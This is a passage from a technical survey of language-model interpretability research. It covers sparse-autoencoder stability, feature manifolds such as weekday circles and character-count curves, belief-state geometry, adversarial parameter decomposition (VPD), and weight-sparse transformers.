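Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself recurred clearly more often than chance would predict.

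In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of another. But those latents were spread over the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones, so they were much less constrained than latents confined to a plane would be. The result supports the explanation, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the explanation covers every unstable latent.

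If latents can be mixtures within a shared subspace, latents from two runs might also match only because their directions happen to be close. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Matched latents activated on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest latent in the other run showed almost no correlation. Stable latents therefore seem to be the same feature found twice, at least in what they respond to. Whether they also have the same effect on the model is untested.

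Lim and colleagues also found that stability depends heavily on how many latents may be active at once ($k$). About 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$, about 56% at $k = 128$, and only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents in the $k = 256$ dictionary never activated, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is barely sparse, and there is little to favour one set of axes over another.

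### What dictionaries leave out

A dictionary that fails to reconstruct part of the activations is incomplete, even if it is perfectly stable. In Leask and colleagues' series of dictionaries, increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced the error by 18% and the last by 6%.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the error would eventually vanish. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of variance for a dictionary of $N$ latents roughly followed

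$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for about a million, and 19% for a billion. The constant is extrapolated from the sizes tested, so it may not be a real floor. Still, larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which one would not expect if each increase in size filled random gaps.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into two parts. They could predict one part with a linear function of the original activation, and this part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it consists of features not yet learned. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the other part stayed about the same size at a fixed level of sparsity, and a better method of choosing which latents to activate barely reduced it. Both parts, including the one that did not shrink, harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

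It is unknown why sparse dictionaries leave part of a model's activity unexplained. Some information may be spread densely over many directions, which a sparse code represents poorly, and some may lie along curves that straight directions can only approximate. Anthropic reported in 2024 that dictionaries for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model nearer the frontier of its time, explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

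### The tool and the model

When two dictionaries for the same network disagree, the disagreement comes from the method used to build them, because the network has not changed. The 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B therefore shows that finding a latent in one run is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit, but it is not evidence that the model's own features are unstable. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and note that broad clusters of meaning may recur more reliably than single latents.

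The stability of latents in the trained model depends on structure that training created. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable. Automated descriptions of the random model's latents could still score well, so a plausible description is much weaker evidence of that structure than stability is.

A latent that recurs across training runs can still be wrong. Training rewards sparsity in every run, so different seeds can lead to the same mistake, and a latent that leaves out "short" could do so every time. The number of latents also doesn't measure how many parts the model has. The 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku may include many combinations of simpler features and still miss other features.

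None of these experiments rules out a single true set of features that better methods would find. But if some regions of activation space have no preferred axes, no list of directions for those regions is the correct one, and a description of each region as a whole could be shorter than a list. In the artificial example, listing the 20 directions separately takes 640 numbers, while giving two axes for their plane and each direction's coordinates within it takes 104.

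## Feature geometry as a shorter description

The days of the week are the usual example of a concept that is easier to describe as one shape than as a list of directions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and others reported that language models' activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. An idealised version is

$$h_d = c + u\cos(2\pi d/7) + v\sin(2\pi d/7),$$

where $d$ is the number of the day, $c$ is the centre, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular axes. Listing the days separately takes seven vectors, while the circle takes three and a formula. The formula also captures which days are neighbours.

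A circle like this is a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a network represents a continuous quantity. A curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, because one number locates any point on it, but it can twist through many dimensions of the surrounding space. A curve can shorten the description more when the quantity has more values.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) gives the most detailed example. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn to count characters. Suppose lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding " aluminum" would make 51, so the model predicts a line break. If the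 atomic number is 50 instead, " tin" fits, and the model writes it.

In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Two or three of the ten latents were active at a time, and blending them reproduced the curve closely.

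Removing the six dimensions at an early layer substantially increased the model's prediction error only when the next token was a line break. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count within those six dimensions.

A curve that bends through six dimensions can store 150 counts while keeping neighbouring counts distinct. With a straight line, the model would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and giving each count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. The bending has the side effect of rippling, in which the similarity between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts move apart. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its near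 neighbours and repelled the rest.

### Comparing two curves

The model represents the line width on another curve. To detect the end of a line, certain attention heads turn the count curve relative to the width curve. In a simplified circular version, count $i$ has angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ has angle $\omega k$. A head that turns the counts by $\omega\varepsilon$ pays attention in proportion to

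$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big),$$

which peaks when $k-i=\varepsilon$, or when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same head therefore works for any line width. If both quantities lay on straight lines through zero, the head could only compute a multiple of $i\times k$, which has no peak near the end of the line. In Haiku, the vectors for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before this step, and almost 1 at the right offset inside the head.

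One such head is not enough, because its output is almost one-dimensional and is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output changes most over a different range, and their sum is a two-dimensional curve with well-separated points. A head takes a weighted average of its inputs and transforms it linearly, so it can't add much curvature by itself. After finding one of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

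Five attention heads in the first layer together give a good estimate of the count, and heads in the second layer refine it. The model finally represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary roughly separates words that fit from words that don't.

The study also examined what the counting heads do in other kinds of text and found an exception that the curves alone would not predict. Some of the heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted the line break, while most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

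### What the geometry saves

Gurnee and colleagues treat latents and curves as two descriptions of the same thing. As the count rises, ten latents switch on and off or, equivalently, a point moves along a curve. The difference in length between the descriptions grows when they also have to cover what the model computes. If ten latents for count interact with ten for width, a full account lists 100 links, while the geometric account only describes how the attention head rotates one curve relative to the other. They call the extra length of the first account a "complexity tax".

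The shorter account was harder to find. The researchers first tried to work without latents and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They also had no geometric account of the parts of the task that involve word meanings. They describe their result as an existence proof more than a general recipe.

### Moving along a curve

If a curve describes how a model uses a concept, moving along it should change the output in an orderly way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers changed the activations at layer 28 step by step, from those for one answer to those for another. The most likely answer passed through the days in order when they followed the fitted curve,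 but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they followed a straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs along the curve than along the straight line.

They also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the fitted curve explained 77% of the variation in the activation paths they found, compared with 42% for a straight line.

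However, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle is really seven separate points. They steered the same model at layer 2, which leaves more of the network to process the change. The output changed little near each day's point and quickly between points. They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours.

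Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, but mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words. The formula for the circle may still be a good summary, but only whole values of $d$ seem meaningful. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are a discrete concept and leave continuous ones, such as colour, to future work.

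A model's activations can also lie on a curve that the model doesn't use. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers lay on a curve, but the model compared the numbers using their positions along single straight directions. One attention head brought the two numbers together, and neurons in two MLP layers compared them over limited ranges and combined the results. The best short description therefore depends on the task as well as the shape of the activations.

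### How dictionaries break up a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They varied one thing at a time in simple sentences such as "They are 40 years old." Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Age, temperature, formality and political bias each varied along a single dimension, while places formed a branching tree. Steering between neighbouring average activations changed the model's outputs smoothly, for example in how it described a temperature.

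A sparse autoencoder could represent a curve with a small group of latents that together span its dimensions, or it could give each latent its own stretch of the curve. The five types of autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues trained did something in between, which they call dilution. Many latents overlapped, and no small group covered the whole curve. For calendar years, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. One simple quantity can therefore take up many latents, which may explain some feature splitting.

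This may also explain why dictionaries disagree about individual latents. When latents were considered jointly, the positions they gave to points on a known curve matched well across dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues looked for curves without knowing them in advance by grouping latents that tended to activate together or exclude one another. This recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new curve for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method unreliable, though, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

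*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that the basic units are one-dimensional features rather than curves, and attributes the curves found with autoencoders to features that activate together. Even if this is right, a curve could still be a useful summary of when those features activate.

### Why the data produce these shapes

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the shapes to a regularity in text. Adjusted for how common each month's name is, the rate at which two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. After this adjustment, January and March, for example, should appear together about as often as June and August.

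Simple word-embedding models learn one vector per word from such statistics. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the statistics depend only on distance around a cycle, the vectors consist of waves. If $x$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ over the year, a month's vector is proportional to

$$(a_1\cos\pi x,\; a_1\sin\pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\;\ldots), \qquad a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\pi n\sigma)^2}}.$$

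The formula for $a_n$ assumes that the association between months falls off exponentially, more slowly for larger $\sigma$. At $\sigma=1$, the second wave is about half as large as the first, and the third is about a third as large as the first. The first pair of coordinates forms a circle, and the smaller ones add ripples. Apart from overall size and orientation, $\sigma$ alone determines the shape. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, similar reasoning gives an open curve.

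The proof covers word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also closely matched activations in large language models. The shapes are also robust. Word embeddings still formed a circle with the months in the right order after the statistics on months appearing with other months were deleted. The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, which provides enough information to order the months.

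Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested the link between data and geometry by imposing a ring order on eight unrelated directions. While Gemma-2-2B wrote text, Jerpelea steered it along one direction at a time, moving between them as if around a ring. A new 110-million-parameter model trained on this text arranged the eight states in ring order, and the true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible. The pattern did not appear when the steering jumped between directions at random. The ring accounted for only 38% of the variance between the states' average activations.

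### Belief states

In one setting, theory can predict the exact shape before training. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states and emit tokens as they go. An ideal observer can't see the state but can keep a list $\eta$ of the probability of each one. After token $x$, the list becomes

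$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If a process has three hidden states, every possible belief about them is a point in a triangle. For one such process, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a close match to this fractal in a two-dimensional part of the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream. The match disappeared when they shuffled which belief was paired with which input.

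In another process, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The model represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

If the same held for language, a short description of the process behind the text would predict the geometry of the model's activations. But these processes had only three to five states and two or three tokens, and nobody knows the hidden states of English. A full set of beliefs about language would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) offers a solution in which a model stores its beliefs about independent variables separately. Ten variables with three states each have 59,049 joint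 states, but separate beliefs about them need only 20 dimensions. Shai and colleagues had not shown how their transformers update beliefs, so a description of the geometry would still lack the mechanism.

### Concepts without an order

The more concepts have a suitable structure, the more geometry shortens a description of a whole model. Most known examples are ordered or cyclic. If $n$ categories are all equally related, their vectors form the corners of a shape with $n-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Describing that shape is hardly shorter than listing the categories. Animals are not all equally related, but it isn't obvious which few coordinates could replace a list of them. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of representing concepts, applies curve-fitting only to ordered concepts such as days and years, and leaves animals to future work.

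Context can supply an order for concepts that have no natural one. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of steps between neighbouring words. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and the researchers could steer the model horizontally across the grid with little vertical change. This extends the approach to unrelated words, although the grid still determined which words were neighbours.

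Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and tetrahedra that might represent beliefs about unordered categories, such as grammatical roles. In five of the 13 candidates, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did. Only one of those five also had good support from steering. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, but an automated evaluator could not reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson regards the results as preliminary.

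## Splitting the weights into parts that act alone

Latents and curves describe a network's activations, which its weights compute from the input. A dictionary of latents can show that a signal for "Texas" follows a signal for "Dallas" without showing which weights turned one into the other. Anyone who wants to change that step, or to know whether it would work the same way on unfamiliar text, has to look at the weights.

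Bushnaq and colleagues also prefer pieces of the network's own weights because they always add up to something the same network could run. A transcoder replaces part of the network with a wider layer of a different design, so it can reach the right output by a method the network could not have used. Splitting the weights also allows researchers to treat attention and MLP layers the same way, since both consist of weight matrices. Researchers have struggled to build a satisfactory equivalent of transcoders for attention.

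Weights do not come in obvious parts, because there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of other matrices. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that search for a sum in which as few terms as possible are needed for each input.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (early 2025), used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. Each component spanned all of the network's weights, so storing one could take as much memory as storing the network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (mid-2025) split each matrix separately into very simple pieces, which take far less memory, and tested them by removing random amounts of the ones that seemed unnecessary.

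That was often enough for toy models. In language models, Bushnaq's team found decompositions that worked when the removals were random but gave worse-than-random predictions when the removals were chosen to do damage. Their 2026 method therefore searches for damaging removals during training and trains the decomposition to withstand them. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition and abbreviate it as VPD, because APD already referred to their first method.

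### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with a read direction $v_c$ and adds that multiple of a write direction $u_c$ to the output. If the dot product is 3, the subcomponent adds $3u_c$. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture.

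A second neural network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. A value of 0 means that removing it, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. To test these values, VPD runs the model with each subcomponent multiplied by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c ,$$

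where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength whatever $r_c$ is. If $g_c$ is 0, it can have any strength from nothing to full. The remainder always counts as unimportant.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce five losses. Two of them measure how much the output changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = D\big(f(x\mid W),\; f(x\mid W'(r))\big).$$

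Here $f(x\mid W)$ is the model's predicted probabilities for text $x$, and $W'(r)$ is the weights with the multipliers applied. $D$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The stochastic loss draws the values of $r$ at random, while the adversarial loss uses values that an optimiser picks to make $D$ as large as it can.

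The minimality loss keeps the list of important subcomponents short. It is the average over positions of

$$\sum_c |g_c|^p ,$$

and $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the loss closer to a plain count of the subcomponents in use.

A frequency loss discourages one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. If $s_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all positions in a batch, this loss is proportional to

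$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c).$$

A subcomponent that the model needs at 1,000 positions contributes about 9,970 to this sum. Two subcomponents needed at 500 positions each contribute a total of about 8,970, so splitting lowers this sum, but it doesn't change the minimality loss. The fifth loss, the average squared entry of $\Delta$, keeps the remainder small.

The tests have to cover every combination of unimportant parts because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score for "his" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly count both as unimportant. But removing only one changes the prediction, so both contribute to it. The same requirement rules out the giant lookup table, since entries made for other texts would interfere if switched on.

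Requiring robustness to every possible removal would be too strict. A network in superposition has many idle circuits that each add a little noise, and an opponent free to choose any removal could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative. The same worst-case problem made proofs about the number-comparing transformer so loose. For evaluation, the team makes the opponent use the same set of removals on a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic flaws. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

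### A model with 67 million parameters

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained on ordinary text. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The team gave its 24 matrices 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that the model noticeably depended on them for at least some tokens. The model used an average of 205 at each token position, or 2.1% of the live ones.

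How well these parts reproduce the model depends on how the remainder is treated. The table gives the prediction error with the remainder left out. In the last column, 27% means that the version predicts text only as well as the original model did after 27% of its training.

| Parts in use | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
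| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the subcomponents make up nearly the whole model. But the error is higher when only the important ones are kept than when random amounts of the others are also present, so the "unimportant" ones were contributing something. The final stretch of training reduces error only slightly, which is why the losses look small in the middle column and large in the last. The only comparable figure the team knows of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces every layer at once, though the two models may not have been equally efficient to train.

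Removals chosen to do damage have a much larger effect. After 20 steps, the search for such removals had raised the divergence from the original predictions to 0.83. The divergence reached 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score under 11, so by step 160 the predictions were confidently wrong. Leo Gao's remark that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests predates VPD, but this result suggests that it still holds.

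With each method trained in its usual way, VPD reproduced the model's MLP layers better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, but those transcoders were brittle. The ones trained on each layer's original activations raised the prediction error by as little as 0.18 when tested on such activations, but by about 3 when each received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered. VPD raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test, as one would expect if its parts belong to the network and have not learned to compensate for each other's mistakes.

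VPD also seems to reveal how many parts there are. The team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main run, and each run used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the latents they were given.

The parts themselves are less consistent. Across runs with different random seeds, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, compared with about 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The latents of single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. If so, the number of parts could be a property of the model even though any particular list of them is partly a choice.

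### Attention without heads

Some behaviours have a shorter description in subcomponents than in the architecture's own units, such as attention heads. Like many language models, this one often attends to the token just before the current one. One head in the second layer does this most clearly, but other heads in that layer do it too, so a description by heads has to include several of them. Most of the behaviour comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which are active at nearly every position and spread across the heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had very little effect.

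That layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so a complete account of where it attends involves 720 pairs, each with its own strength in each head and at each distance. Some pairs overlap in function. One detects phrases such as "it is", and another detects "there is" and "here are" but also responds to "it is". The detector for "it is" often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and a faithful description would have to include these incorrect links.

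### Six parts or 150

The team traced a single prediction through all four layers, using the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the fewest subcomponents that preserved this prediction, and the result depended on the search method.

When they simply switched everything else off, six subcomponents were enough. Four form a path from "princess", in which two in the first layer's MLP detect that the word is female and two in the last layer's attention carry this information to the position of "lost". The other two, in the third layer's MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. This explanation is appealing, and it also worked for "The lady lost her crown."

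With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the full model's. This is the same warning sign as when the attention heads did better alone than the intact network. When an opponent could choose how much of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts raise the probability of "her", but they do not suppress the other pathways that favour different words.

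Searching with the opponent present gave 150 subcomponents. These kept the probability at 0.443 under attack, so even 150 parts miss some of the computation. The six-part explanation still appears in the larger graph as its two strongest pathways, and ablating the last step of the "princess" path in the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The researchers did not try to explain the remaining parts.

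For "The prince lost his crown", the same procedure gave 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the first sentence reappeared at the same positions. A six-part version of this circuit predicted "his" even when the sentence was about a princess, which suggests that the model treats male pronouns as the default. If 150 parts is typical for an easy prediction in a four-layer model, many published circuits are probably too small. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of the literature, because most researchers test a circuit by removing everything outside it in one fixed way.

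### Editing by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. The team found several subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

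They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. After training on 947 examples, LoRA produced the surprised faces with fewer side effects than the edit. After training on only ten, it disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but unrelated text more. The edit needed no training examples, although the decomposition had required a long training run. The researchers say they picked this behaviour because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The experiment is good evidence that they understood this subcomponent, but gives little indication of how many others could be edited as cleanly.

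### Short for one token, long for the model

Bushnaq and colleagues give no total for the length of their description, but the sizes of the matrices are enough to work one out. Activations in the residual stream have 768 numbers and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. A subcomponent of an attention matrix therefore stores $768+768=1{,}536$ numbers, and one of an MLP matrix stores $768+3{,}072=3{,}840$. The 9,972 live subcomponents hold between

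$$9{,}972\times 1{,}536\approx 15\text{ million}\quad\text{and}\quad 9{,}972\times 3{,}840\approx 38\text{ million}$$

numbers, depending on how they divide between the two kinds. The matrices they describe hold 28 million. The paper gives the division for the second layer, where 386 of the 848 live subcomponents belong to attention. If the other layers had the same proportions, the total would be almost exactly 28 million.

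The decomposition is therefore about as long as the weights when it describes the whole model, but much shorter when it describes the computation for a single token. The 205 subcomponents in use for a token hold 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the weights. Someone who already has the full list of subcomponents needs about 1,400 bits to identify which 205 are in use.

Even this leaves out the rule for when each subcomponent matters. The network that supplies the importance values has eight layers and is much wider than the model. By the same kind of arithmetic, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. The original model runs without this network, and a better method might use a smaller one. But someone who had only the list of subcomponents could not tell which 205 a new sentence would use without further computation.

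People would read labels for the subcomponents rather than the numbers. The researchers had a language model write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents, about 80,000 words in total, which is the length of a novel. Some labels miss part of what their subcomponent does, and none explains how subcomponents combine. The graphs for "princess" and "prince" show how strongly one part influenced another on a given sentence, but nobody could compute the output from them. A full account would also need to include how the parts interact inside the MLP neurons, which the team has only begun to study.

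### Decomposing larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried to extend the approach to larger models. Their method jointly learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one weight components, each switched on or off by one latent. It scores the components on how well they reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, whereas VPD scores its parts on the model's final predictions, so its training signal has to pass back through every later layer.

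The new method was tested on one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one taken from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time for the new method's components, and 37%, 20% and 22% for VPD's. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the new method's components most closely tied to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

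VPD may be a little more usable beyond small models than these numbers suggest. Its creators say that each new model usually needs several settings retuned, and a rival team may not have found the best ones. A more serious reservation is that Cao and colleagues left out the losses that make unimportant parts removable in any combination, because those losses had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their components are readable and editable, but there is less reason to think that explanations of different inputs would fit together into an account of the whole matrix.

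They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, and recovered parts of a well-known circuit for choosing between names. In one MLP layer, a component responds to NBC, ABC and Fox, and feeds into another that is active in news contexts generally. The decomposition has 442,368 components, which take about a billion numbers to store in full, twelve times as many as the original matrices. Some components were coarser than the mechanism they belonged to, such as one for "the token after a name" in a circuit that has to distinguish between names.

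### Training the weights to be sparse

All these methods look for simple parts in weights that training left tangled. Gao and colleagues instead changed the training, which causes most of their approach's drawbacks. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. This left each neuron with only a few connections to explain.

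They then looked for the smallest circuit for a given task. They gave each neuron, attention channel, and connection point to the residual stream a switch, and an optimiser turned off as many as it could while keeping the task error below a target. Turning a part off fixed it at its average activation. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and ordinary models comes from this search.

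The result can be as simple as the circuit for closing a string. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses nine. The circuit is the same for every input in the task, unlike the graphs for single prompts.

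A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. In a long nested list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so we can predict that the average will fall and the model will wrongly close the list with only one bracket. The complete model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused the complete model to close a flat list twice.

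Predictions like these are better evidence than a high score for the circuit by itself. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post from February 2026, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the full models compute. The princess example shows how that could happen, because the pruning also tests only one way of removing everything else. Gao and colleagues did run the reverse test, and deleting just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task. They accept that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect check.

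It is also unclear how much of a sparse model someone could explain without first choosing a task. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* started with single weights and used a language model to write a short rule for when each one matters. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect, and keeping it only elsewhere preserved at most 25%. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao's models and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

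Many of the remaining weights have almost no measurable effect, so a description could perhaps leave them out. But most of the influential weights also lacked a reliable rule, and a rule of this kind only predicts when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Sparse activity instead of sparse weights

Another way to get readable parts is to limit how many neurons can be active, without splitting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the strongest activations can be active at any position. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its normal probability. Across 15 other prompts, 14 reached the same level within 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These counts cover only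 MLP neurons, and the test again uses only one method of removing everything else, so they are not comparable with VPD's 150.

Readability was cheaper here than one might expect. Across 35 models, the prediction error was roughly proportional to

$$M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the width of the MLP layers relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore takes layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same. Whether this holds for models that learn from more than children's stories is unknown.

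The active neurons in this model are known exactly, so it can also be used to test other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the right number of latents. The transcoder's latents matched the true write directions with an average similarity of 0.71, and the autoencoder's with 0.47. They also trained an ordinary, narrower layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the narrower layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons, as superposition predicts. This shows how a layer that looks untidy can have a tidier but much wider equivalent.

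### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post from the same project, calls this the "terrible cost" of being sure that parts interact only where there is a visible connection. Part of the extra computation could be reduced, because it comes from neurons that die during training and from hardware and software that work best on dense matrices.

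With the number of non-zero weights fixed, wider models predicted text better and had smaller circuits. But in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as an open challenge.

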